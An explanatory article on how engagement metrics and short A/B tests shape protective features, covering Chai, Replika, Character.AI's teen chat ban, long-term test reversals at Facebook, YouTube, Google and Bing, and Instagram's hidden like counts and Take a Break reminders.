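Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the added conversation was good for users. They report nothing on loneliness, sleep, distress, dependence or time spent with other people, and they don't break the results down by age. None of the tests had a guardrail metric for harm.

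The measure of conversation length also excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages. This made statistical sense, because a few very long chats could dominate an average. On 25 October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten or fewer messages, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. But the exclusion removed around 6,400 conversations of more than 500 messages, where signs of compulsive use would be easiest to find. The metric would not change if a new reward model lengthened a conversation from 500 messages to 5,000.

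Chai limited users of its free version to 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped at exactly that number. Paying for the premium service removed the limit. The company was evidently willing to interrupt conversations when doing so encouraged people to subscribe.

### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika, an app made by Luka, lets people create a companion and choose the kind of relationship to have with it. Paying subscribers could have a romantic relationship that included erotic role-play. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. That month, Replika's chatbots began refusing erotic role-play.

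The change distressed many users. Some described it as losing a partner, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that users could switch back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

The removal and restoration were a response to pressure from regulators and users, and there is no documented test of either. Kuyda denied that the Italian order caused the removal and said the company wanted to set its own safety standards.

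Restoring the feature only for existing users is easier to defend than restoring it for everyone would have been. Its sudden removal had hurt people who already depended on it, including some the restriction might have been meant to protect. The partial restoration reduced that harm without encouraging new users to form the same attachment. But Luka published no evidence on whether the people who switched back were better off, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the compromise worked. Withdrawing the feature more gradually might have protected existing users better.

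### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users created, such as a film hero or an imaginary therapist. It became popular with teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind. Other families sued over the following year.

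In August 2025, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to Character.AI, Chai, Replika and other AI companies, promising to use all their authority to protect children from exploitation by AI products (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). On 28 October, two US senators announced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

Character.AI announced its ban the next day. According to Fortune (2025), under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, and until then the company would limit them to two hours a day at first, then gradually less. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced a system to estimate or check users' ages.

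Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company acknowledged questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Microsoft had capped Bing Chat conversations to stop bad replies, but Character.AI was responding to a broader concern that long conversations could harm teenagers even if every reply was acceptable. Futurism pointed out that Character.AI cited no internal safety research in its announcement and did not mention the lawsuits.

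Character.AI expected usage to fall somewhat. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. SiliconANGLE reported that about 10% of users would leave. A 10% loss would have been 20 times the 0.5% margin in the earlier release-test example, so an ordinary engagement guardrail would have blocked the ban.

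The real loss could have been larger, because some teenagers had probably lied about their age, or smaller, because others may have stayed for the stories and videos or got past the age checks. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the verification plan, although child-safety advocates praised the ban. Character.AI has not published a before-and-after comparison. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in an October 2026 court filing, but that may be an older figure.

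Anand said the decision would stand whatever users thought of it, according to Mashable. There is no sign that the company has reversed it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the ban as applying from 25 November 2025. A year later, Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* still described the removal of open-ended chat without mentioning any change.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The reported finances suggest that turning teenagers away did not cause the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media reported from the chief executive's court declaration. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded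 $5.3 million a month. By August 2026, it was losing $8–9 million a month.

If under-18s accounted for a tenth of both revenue and computing costs, losing all of them would have reduced the company's monthly revenue by at most about $0.5 million and its computing costs by $1 million, so the ban would have slightly reduced its losses. Having fewer users could still have made the company less attractive to investors, but it did not list the ban among its reasons for the bankruptcy, which were high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators.

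### Who could lift each limit

Microsoft's executives could raise Bing Chat's cap whenever they were satisfied with the product, and Kuyda could restore erotic role-play for users who complained. At Chai, anyone could pay to remove the message limit. Character.AI's managers could also end their ban, but would have had to defend that decision to dozens of attorneys general and to any court hearing a new lawsuit.

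Outside pressure probably helped keep Character.AI's ban in place, but the ban was also easier to keep than the other limits. It affected roughly a tenth of the company's users, while Microsoft's cap applied to everyone on Bing Chat and Replika's restriction took away something that people had paid for. Three companies are too few to separate these explanations, especially as Replika partly reversed its restriction while a regulator was still taking action against it.

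The companies would also need different evidence to justify lifting a limit. Microsoft could count bad replies in long chats within days. Character.AI would have to show that open-ended chat does not harm teenagers over months, and it could hardly test this by restoring chat to a random group of minors. It could instead follow users through their eighteenth birthdays, when they regain access, and compare their sleep, mood and social lives before and after. Other things change at 18, such as leaving school, but a sharp change within weeks of the birthday would still be some evidence of chat's effect.

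The decision may soon pass to a new owner. On 2 December 2026, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18 and is committed to maintaining Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards".

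The announcement doesn't mention the chat ban. Attorneys general had told the bankruptcy court in October that any sale must address child safety and age checks. In November they objected that the proposed terms would not require a buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). Leaving out minors' accounts addresses part of that objection, but it would not stop the new owner from letting teenagers sign up and chat again. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

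## When longer tests changed the verdict at Facebook and Google

A two-week test can lead a company to reject a protective feature that would have raised usage after a year. If this happens often, companies could solve much of the problem by running longer tests, without giving up metrics such as daily active users. Facebook, Google and Microsoft have seen misleading early results in experiments on social media feeds, notifications and search engines. None of these experiments involved a chatbot.

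### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) reports that the company's engineers and data scientists trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then moved those posts lower in people's feeds.

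In early tests, people saw less objectionable material but also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of times people opened it, which the company called sessions. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary that the newspaper reviewed. The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted more posts but pushed each one down less. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

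Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that no change to the feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". He added that the people who had spoken to the newspaper had no decision-making authority. His statement does not rule out usage as one reason among several, and according to the internal summary, the team tried a different approach because sessions had fallen.

The survey question was also an imperfect measure of harm, since people may call a post bad for the world just because they dislike its politics. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) mentions a claim by former employees that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

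Roose and colleagues don't give the length of the tests or the size of the fall in sessions. If people had come to prefer the calmer feed over several months, sessions might have recovered without Facebook weakening the change. The company had another chance to find out whether people would come to prefer a calmer feed that November, when it gave more weight to the quality of news publishers days after the US presidential election. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

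### Fewer notifications and less clickbait

Facebook ran a test of its notifications for more than a year, sending one group of users only the notifications it considered relevant to them. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group, probably because people learn to ignore notifications, or switch them off, when most of them are useless. Meta's analysts published the experiment in 2022, and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises it without giving the size of either change.

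Some notification cuts don't need a long test. Engineers at Instagram, which Meta also owns, had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them. They switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make, since some people would have opened the app without one. Meta (2022) reports that the change substantially reduced the number of notifications without lowering engagement.

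Facebook also tested removing some of its protections by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the ranking formula that push down low-quality posts. The most important of these terms dealt with clickbait and "adsfarm" content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, after one month the group was more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users.

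YouTube got a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, a loss as large as the margin in the earlier release-test example. After three months, they were watching more than a holdout group without the change. A product team that stopped the test at three weeks would have had a good statistical reason to reject the change.

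The two-year Facebook result is harder to interpret than the one-month result. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company usually keeps changing its product during a long experiment, so the final difference reflects a series of changes. Still, Facebook's and YouTube's results went in the same direction, and both involve material that many users find irritating.

### How Google measured ad blindness

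Showing more ads on a search page raises revenue immediately because people have more of them to click. If the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ad blindness. A long A/B test measures the immediate and learned effects together, and changes in season or in Google's own systems can shift the immediate effect by more than the entire learned effect.

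*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate them. In the first, Google shows two groups different ads for several months, then shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from their earlier experience. This method works well, but Google has to wait months for a result.

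The second method gives results while the experiment is still running. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Each day it picks a new random sample from a large pool of users who normally see the existing advertisements, and shows that sample the new version for that day only. These users see the same advertisements as the long-term group but have almost no experience of them.

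Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a Microsoft paper, set out the calculation. For people who have had the change since the start, the average of a metric in period t is

α + βₜ + τ + δₜ

where α is the normal level, βₜ is anything peculiar to that period, such as Christmas, τ is the immediate effect and δₜ is the learned effect. For people who see the change for the first time in that period, the average is α + βₜ + τ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

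δₜ = average of the long-term group − average of the new group

The seasonal and immediate effects cancel out. If the long-term group eventually clicks on 2.76% of the advertisements it sees, while people new to those advertisements click on 3.00%, then experience has made the long-term group 8% less likely to click.

Google found that the learned effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following an exponential curve:

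δ(t) = δ∞ × (1 − e^(−t/θ))

Here δ∞ is the final learned effect and θ sets how fast people learn. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5% immediately but eventually make people 8% less likely to click, and θ is 60 days. After two weeks, people are only 1.7% less likely to click, and revenue is still up by 3.3%. The extra revenue disappears after about 54 days, and the company eventually earns 3.4% less than before, so a company that relied on a two-week test would launch a change that loses money in the long run.

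Google's studies, described in *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), usually lasted about three months each. They showed that ad blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages those ads led to. The researchers built a model that predicted this learned effect from measures available in a short test. They used its predictions in an overall evaluation criterion, so a short test of extra ads could count the clicks Google would lose later.

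In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to how satisfied users were after they clicked an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they were describing their own work and had few studies to build their model on. They also found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict.

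Sadeghi and colleagues note that Google's method needs a large pool of users and significant changes to the testing system. They propose a less demanding method that measures how the gap between the ordinary treatment and control groups changes over time. This requires no third group, but a seasonal effect can look like learning if it affects the two groups differently.

### Bing's bug and the change of criterion

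A company can also avoid some wrong verdicts by choosing a better metric. During one experiment at Bing, a bug gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked more relevant next to the bad results. Bing's executives judged the company's progress by its share of queries and its revenue, so the bug counted as a large improvement by those measures.

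Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain the result by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group. When a search engine improves, people should normally need fewer queries per session to find what they came for, and sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion.

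By this formula, a 10% rise in queries per session gains Bing nothing if people come back about 9% less often. In another Bing experiment, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, Microsoft deliberately made search results less relevant. People at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Microsoft saw a similar problem on its MSN home page, where it replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people kept clicking because they expected the old button, then learned it had changed. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

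Sessions per user is a good measure for a search engine because someone who gets bad results can easily switch to another. It works less well for a companion chatbot, whose users may keep returning out of dependence.

### How often a longer test changes the answer

Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that a gain in a short test rarely becomes a loss in a long one, or the reverse. Netflix examined 200 A/B tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft looked for statistically significant results that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none.

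The participants also thought that published research exaggerates the number of reversals, because surprising results are more interesting. But they said reversals are more common in some cases, including changes to content quality signals. Those signals are among the closest things a feed has to a safety feature, so the general rule is less reassuring for protective changes than for most others.

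Reversals may also be less rare than reported, because teams usually stop a test early if it shows a very large loss. Companies therefore have less evidence about what happens after a bad start than after a good one. If a protective feature sharply lowered use in its first week, the test would rarely run long enough to show a recovery. Netflix's two-month comparison would also be too short to detect a reversal that took a year.

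Longer tests can make a protective change look worse, too. According to the workshop participants, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its final size. At that pace, an effect that follows an exponential curve would reach only about 28% of its final size in two weeks. A feature that lowers daily use by 0.4% after two weeks, within a margin of 0.5%, could eventually lower it by about 1.4%.

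Time spent on a platform can keep falling after it introduces a chronological feed, which some policymakers favour over ranking by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling. In a separate 2020 experiment, chronological feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The chronological feed was also a poor safety measure on Facebook, where its users saw a 70% higher share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

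Running a test longer doesn't always make the result more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Microsoft's key metrics, the confidence interval did not narrow as the experiment continued and more users joined.

### When usage never recovers

If a company judges a feature by use or revenue, a longer test can save the feature only if it eventually raises one of them. Clickbait and useless notifications annoy a large share of users, who then use the product less, so removing them can eventually raise use. Poor advertisements also cost Google money because the people who saw them stopped clicking.

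The same reasoning fails when a feature imposes a small cost on everyone to protect a few people. Let c be the share of total usage that the feature costs, and h the share of usage that comes from the people it protects. The most the company can win back by keeping those people is h, so unless the feature also makes other people use the product more, it can pay for itself only if

h > c

The hypothetical break reminder lowered active days by 0.8%, and about 0.15% of users were in acute distress in a given week. Suppose all of those users would have quit without the reminder and stay because of it. If they use the chatbot as often as everyone else, the company regains less than a fifth of the lost active days. Even if they use it every day, they account for only about 0.35% of active days, which is less than half the loss, so the reminder would fail however long the test ran.

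The calculation is worse when the people at risk keep coming back. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every night about a conspiracy he believes he has found. The reminder helps him see friends again, and he now uses the chatbot two days a week. The company's metric falls by five active days a week, and the loss is the same after a year as after two weeks.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defends long-term return as a metric on much the same grounds as OpenAI. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, he argues that people who return to a product for months or years are "getting something out of it". That is a good reason to prefer long-term return to clicks, but people can get something out of a product and still be worse off overall, as many gamblers are.

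A company could measure well-being directly during a long test, but the results so far are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to feeds usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new "meaningful social interaction" ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the ranking and a group kept off it for six months.

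Feeds may have little effect on most people's well-being, but a small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few. If a change lowers well-being by half a standard deviation for 4% of users and does nothing to the rest, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are fine for many people but may harm someone with an eating disorder. They report that companies have had more success with narrow goals, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, than with raising general well-being.

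### Long-term holdouts and signals other than engagement

Some companies already rank posts partly by signals other than engagement, such as quality scores and survey answers. In the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, five of seven platforms said they used surveys about individual posts. Only a few people answer, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would. One platform reported a weak typical correlation, about 0.2, between its predictions and people's real answers.

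These signals can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, although other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point. If a company adopts only the signals that improve retention, a survey about harm has to improve retention too, like any other change.

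Some improvements may not require a trade-off. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that a different approach to ranking reduced political polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. A company that measured only engagement would have no reason to either adopt or reject such a change.

The most detailed proposal for longer tests is in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by researchers, technologists and policy experts. It would require platforms to continuously run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. Platforms would also have to disclose the metrics they use to judge product teams, and measure and publish the total harm their recommendations do to groups at risk.

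The Knight-Georgetown Institute says in a later commentary, *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, that most platforms don't run holdouts longer than a business quarter. Sigerson and colleagues found at least seven platforms that had run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Long holdouts are hard for small companies, which have few users to spare and need them to test new features.

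Publishing the results of year-long holdouts would help outsiders find harmful changes that companies had already launched. It would help less with a protective feature that failed its first test, because the company would never launch it to the users outside the holdout. To find out whether usage recovers, a company would have to keep running some tests that looked like failures. The institute's proposal to measure harm to at-risk groups is more useful when usage never recovers, because it doesn't depend on whether the people harmed keep returning.

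A holdout also harms people if it withholds a protection that works. Facebook left a random group of users with weaker protection against low-quality posts for two years to measure the effect. That may be acceptable for clickbait, but withholding help from people at risk of suicide would be much harder to justify. A company could instead compare a moderate protection with a stronger one, so that everyone has some protection.

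Sigerson and colleagues say chatbot companies may also struggle to predict the long-term effects of changing a model or its system prompt. A year-long holdout would be awkward for a whole model, because OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 in about seven months and would have had to keep an outdated model running for the comparison. A holdout would be easier for a break reminder, which can stay the same while the model changes.

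## Instagram's hidden like counts and break reminders

A company that doubts a protective feature can make it opt-in instead of launching it to everyone or dropping it. An opt-in feature stays off until a person turns it on, while an opt-out feature is on by default but can be turned off.

Instagram chose to offer two features meant to help teenagers as opt-in settings. One, which Instagram began testing in 2019 as Project Daisy, hid the number of likes on posts. The other, Take a Break, introduced in 2021, reminded users to take breaks. Both concern a social media feed, not a chatbot, but they have an unusually full public record. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed Project Daisy's test results in 2021, and witnesses testified about Take a Break at a federal trial in August 2026.

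### The Project Daisy tests

Instagram normally shows how many people have liked a post. In a test called Project Daisy, people could see the count on their own posts but not on other people's. The company announced the test in April 2019, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. That November, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the aim was to make the app "less of a competition", mainly for young people.

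The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) describes two versions of hidden like counts in its complaint against Meta over Instagram's effects on young users. "Pure Daisy" hid the counts on everyone else's posts, while "Popular Daisy" left them visible on some accounts with large followings. Massachusetts alleges that both versions reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts) and that Pure Daisy worked better.

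*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft working paper from the Shorenstein Center at Harvard University, reproduces results from the documents Haugen disclosed. From 14 November to 25 December 2019, Instagram gave 12% of its monthly users a prototype that hid like counts. The table shows how their behaviour differed from that of people who could see like counts, with the margin of error in brackets.

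| Metric | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | −0.09% (±0.07) | +0.02% (±0.16) |
| App sessions | −0.28% (±0.21) | −0.34% (±0.40) |
| Time spent | −0.29% (±0.24) | −0.19% (±0.49) |
| Likes given | −1.16% (±0.32) | −1.04% (±0.40) |
| Comments | −2.13% (±0.70) | −2.67% (±1.03) |
| Accounts followed | −0.99% (±0.44) | −1.23% (±0.64) |

Each of these losses is statistically significant across all users. Teenagers liked, commented and followed less, but the test did not establish that they opened the app less often or spent less time on it.

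Advertising revenue fell by 1.0%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. People saw about as many ads as before, but in the last two weeks of the test they clicked on 0.9% fewer. A 1% loss is $100 million for every $10 billion of annual revenue, though the margin of error puts the loss between $10 million and $190 million.

Project Daisy would have failed a release rule like Spotify's. With a margin of 0.5%, the loss of daily active users is small enough to pass a non-inferiority test, but it is statistically significant, and Spotify's full rule also blocks any change that makes a metric significantly worse. Time spent narrowly fails the non-inferiority test, because the data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.53%, and revenue fails it by much more. Among teenagers alone, none of the three broad measures of use fell significantly, so a company that relied on inferiority tests for those measures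 would not have blocked the change.

Facebook tested the idea in Australia and got similar results, with 0.45% fewer sessions. Its researchers recommended against launching there because like counts were "not a top concern for people". Teenagers made up about 5% of Facebook's users, so a benefit confined to them would barely have changed the average across all users.

### What changed for young users

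Instagram also surveyed people before the experiment and in its third and seventh weeks. About 2,700 younger users in each group answered the last survey. Those who couldn't see other people's like counts compared their likes with other people's less often. Their average score was 2.44, compared with 2.64 in the control group. They also cared slightly less about how many likes they got.

The reported correlation for the change in comparing likes is 0.07, or a drop of about 0.14 standard deviations. This effect is small, but larger than the usual effect of a feed change on broad measures of well-being. The gap between the groups had also grown slightly since the third week, which fits Massachusetts' allegation that Daisy's effect on negative comparison increased over time.

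General well-being did not improve. Younger users with hidden counts rated how good they had felt when looking at their feeds at 3.51 on average, and those with visible counts rated it 3.52. Scores for meaningful interactions and a sense of belonging did not change reliably either. Older users with hidden counts felt slightly worse in the third week, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the seventh.

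With that many answers, the margin of error on younger users' well-being is about 0.05 standard deviations. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, but the survey could easily have missed a large benefit to a few people.

Hiding the counts also made it harder for users to tell which posts were popular, and some had relied on like counts to decide what was worth their attention. One participant told researchers that he might scroll past a joke but would read it if it had a hundred thousand likes.

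A separate internal study in early 2020 surveyed about 100,000 people, some of them twice, and found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison overall by 2%. People compare more than likes, and can still envy a friend's holiday photograph when the like count is hidden.

### From a planned default to an opt-in

The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, but described "the case for shipping" as "a judgment call". The team cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics". The company planned to begin the launch on 3 March 2020, then held it back. A later internal document gave two options, either launching Daisy with further research and adjustments or blocking the launch because Daisy had failed to meet commercial requirements, including revenue targets.

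According to Massachusetts's complaint, Meta's researchers recommended Daisy again in October 2020, but Meta refused to implement it in full. The complaint alleges that Meta stopped funding the team later that year and that Daisy had "non-trivial revenue impacts". It quotes one employee who called the project "such a rare case" in which a product change could improve well-being for almost everyone.

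In May 2021, Meta gave everyone on Instagram the option to hide like counts, and said the same controls would reach Facebook within weeks. The counts stayed visible unless people changed the setting. Meta's *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* said hiding them had been "beneficial for some and annoying to others". According to Platformer, Mosseri told reporters that the change had affected people's feelings and use of the app less than the company expected. He also called it "pretty polarizing".

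Massachusetts alleges that Meta falsely claimed Daisy was less effective than the company had hoped. The leaked results partly support Meta, since general well-being didn't change and the effect on use was small. But they also support the claim that Daisy reduced negative social comparison, as intended. The dispute is therefore partly over what counts as well-being. Massachusetts quotes Meta's own research as describing less negative social comparison as "a measure of well-being in and of itself".

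Meta's announcement did not mention advertising revenue, although the documents show that its staff had considered blocking the launch because of it. The documents don't show that revenue decided the outcome, and managers also had reason to hesitate because the survey results were mixed.

### How much the default mattered

Massachusetts alleges that Meta knew hiding like counts would do little if users had to opt in. The state's complaint quotes researchers who wrote that an opt-in "won't actually be effective" at reducing social comparison. An employee wrote in October 2020 that most users would never change the setting. According to an internal document from August 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when hiding was opt-in, while 35% left them hidden when it was opt-out.

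The default therefore changed the feature's reach by a factor of nearly 50. As a rough calculation, if hiding counts costs 1% of the revenue from each person who has them hidden, then on $10 billion of revenue the opt-in would cost about $720,000 and hiding them by default about $35 million. If the feature does the same good for each person who has it, the opt-in also reduces the total benefit by a factor of nearly 50, so each dollar lost does no more good than it would under the default.

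The 35% also supports Meta's claim that opinion was divided. Nearly two-thirds of people turned the counts back on when Instagram hid them, which suggests that many disliked the change enough to look for the setting. But this weakens the argument that Meta needed an opt-in to give people a choice, because the opt-out version also gave them one and most of them used it. The opt-in changed the outcome for people who had no strong view or didn't know about the setting.

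People who choose a protection may also benefit from it more than the average user. A teenager who knows that like counts make her miserable has a reason to look for the setting that hides them. That would make an opt-in somewhat more effective than one would expect from the number of people who use it, though it could not help those who don't recognise the problem or never find the setting.

According to Massachusetts, like counts were still visible by default in October 2023. Meta agreed to limit them in an August 2026 settlement announced by the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

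### How Take a Break worked

Instagram had offered tools for managing time since 2018. A "Daily Limit" let people choose how long to spend on the app each day, but when they went over, it only showed a notification they could dismiss. Massachusetts quotes employees who noted that another tool, a display of time spent, had low reach and that the company "did no in-app education about it".

Take a Break, launched in December 2021, had a similar design. Users turned it on and chose how long to scroll before a reminder suggested a pause. They could dismiss the reminder and keep scrolling. Massachusetts alleges that users dismissed it 40 times as often as they followed it, and that employees described this as a sign of "super low value".

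Take a Break was therefore limited, because few people turned it on and those who did could ignore it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified at the 2026 trial that it was "designed to fail". The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that he compared it to an airbag that a driver has to switch on at the start of every journey.

### Volichenko's testimony

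California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought the case in Oakland, California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the court that the trial was about whether Meta had lied about how addictive its features were, and that there would be no case if the company had said nothing. Meta denied the accusations. The evidence about Take a Break therefore concerned both how well the feature worked and what Meta had told the public.

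George Volichenko, a data scientist, worked on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023. Soon after he arrived, he had to find out how many teenagers were using Take a Break. His team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched it on and then taken the break. A later review found that the figure was 0.2%, which he called "a drop in the ocean".

Volichenko testified that his team had asked for the reminder to be on by default. According to MLex (2026), team members thought it unrealistic to seek this for all teenagers, so they narrowed the proposal to 13-year-olds joining Instagram. Leaders rejected the narrower proposal too. Volichenko said, "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", referring to how long and how often people used Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*).

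He described a fear that a default would cause large declines, which he said "multiple levels of leadership" would have to report upwards and explain. Facebook's feed engineers faced similar pressure because they had to explain every drop in likes or comments. A manager who approved the default would be responsible for an immediate, visible loss, while the benefit might never appear in a metric that anyone reviewed.

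The leaders appear to have acted on a forecast. The trial reports describe expected losses of engagement but no A/B test of Take a Break as a default. Volichenko complained that his team had limited freedom to "design and test and launch" features that would help. If Instagram never ran such a test, nobody could find out whether engagement would have fallen as feared, or whether the reminder would have helped teenagers who had not asked for it.

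In a separate case, US school districts allege more broadly that Meta blocked tests of safety features that might harm growth, and deliberately made safety features for young people ineffective and rarely used, according to *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025). Meta called its safety work "broadly effective" and said the plaintiffs relied on selected quotations.

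Volichenko also testified that when he raised the low adoption figures, his manager told him not to worry too much about them and said the team existed partly to protect the company against coming lawsuits. This is Volichenko's account of a private conversation, and he was a critic of the company who had resigned over its values. But he testified under subpoena and without payment, and internal documents independently support his central point that very few teenagers used the feature.

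### How both percentages can be true

On 7 December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to Congress, Meta published a post under his name about new safety features. He wrote that in early tests, "more than 90 per cent" of the teenagers who set reminders had left them on, as quoted in SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. An internal document shown at the trial put adoption among teenagers at 1.8%, and Volichenko's team had measured 0.165%.

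These percentages count different things. Suppose Instagram has 100,000 teenage users and the figures all apply to the same period:

- 1,800 turn on the reminder, which is 1.8% of the total.
- At least 1,620 of them keep it on, which is 90% of those who turned it on.
- Fewer than 165 ever take the break, which is less than 0.165% of the total.

The three figures may come from different dates or use slightly different definitions, so the example shows only that they are compatible. In the example, about 9% of people who turn on the reminder ever follow it. That also fits Massachusetts' allegation about dismissals, because if people followed one reminder in 41, someone who saw four would have about a 9% chance of following at least one.

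A high retention rate is weak evidence that a setting works, because most people leave settings alone. That is why few people turned on Take a Break, and why few of those who did turned it off again. The 90% who kept it on include anyone who dismissed every reminder.

Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that Mosseri confirmed under questioning that parents had no way of knowing that only 1 to 2% of teenagers would use the feature, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure. A parent who read only that 90% kept the reminders on could easily have concluded that most teenagers had them.

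In cross-examination, Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, said that even 0.2% adoption meant "hundreds of thousands of teens", and Volichenko agreed. For 0.2% to be at least 200,000 people, Instagram would need at least 100 million teenage users. A tool that helped 200,000 of them could be worth having, but the other 99.8 million would have gone without that help.

Stekloff also established that Take a Break would not suit every teenager with a problem. Someone who opened the app many times a day for a few minutes might never trigger a reminder based on continuous scrolling. Low adoption therefore doesn't mean that everyone who went without the feature needed it, and even turning it on by default would not have helped some of the people it was meant for.

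When Stekloff asked whether the company's communication had been a sham, Volichenko answered, "No, it was accurate". He said the team had reached its goal but that the goal was not ambitious enough. His answer weakens the claim that Meta published a false number, but readers could still have gotten a false impression from an accurate percentage if they didn't know what it was a percentage of.

His answer also shows how a company can count an unsuccessful safety feature as a success. A team whose goal is to launch a tool, or to reach a small number of users, can meet that goal without reducing excessive use. Volichenko said of Take a Break that "the primary thing it was supposed to address" had not materially changed.

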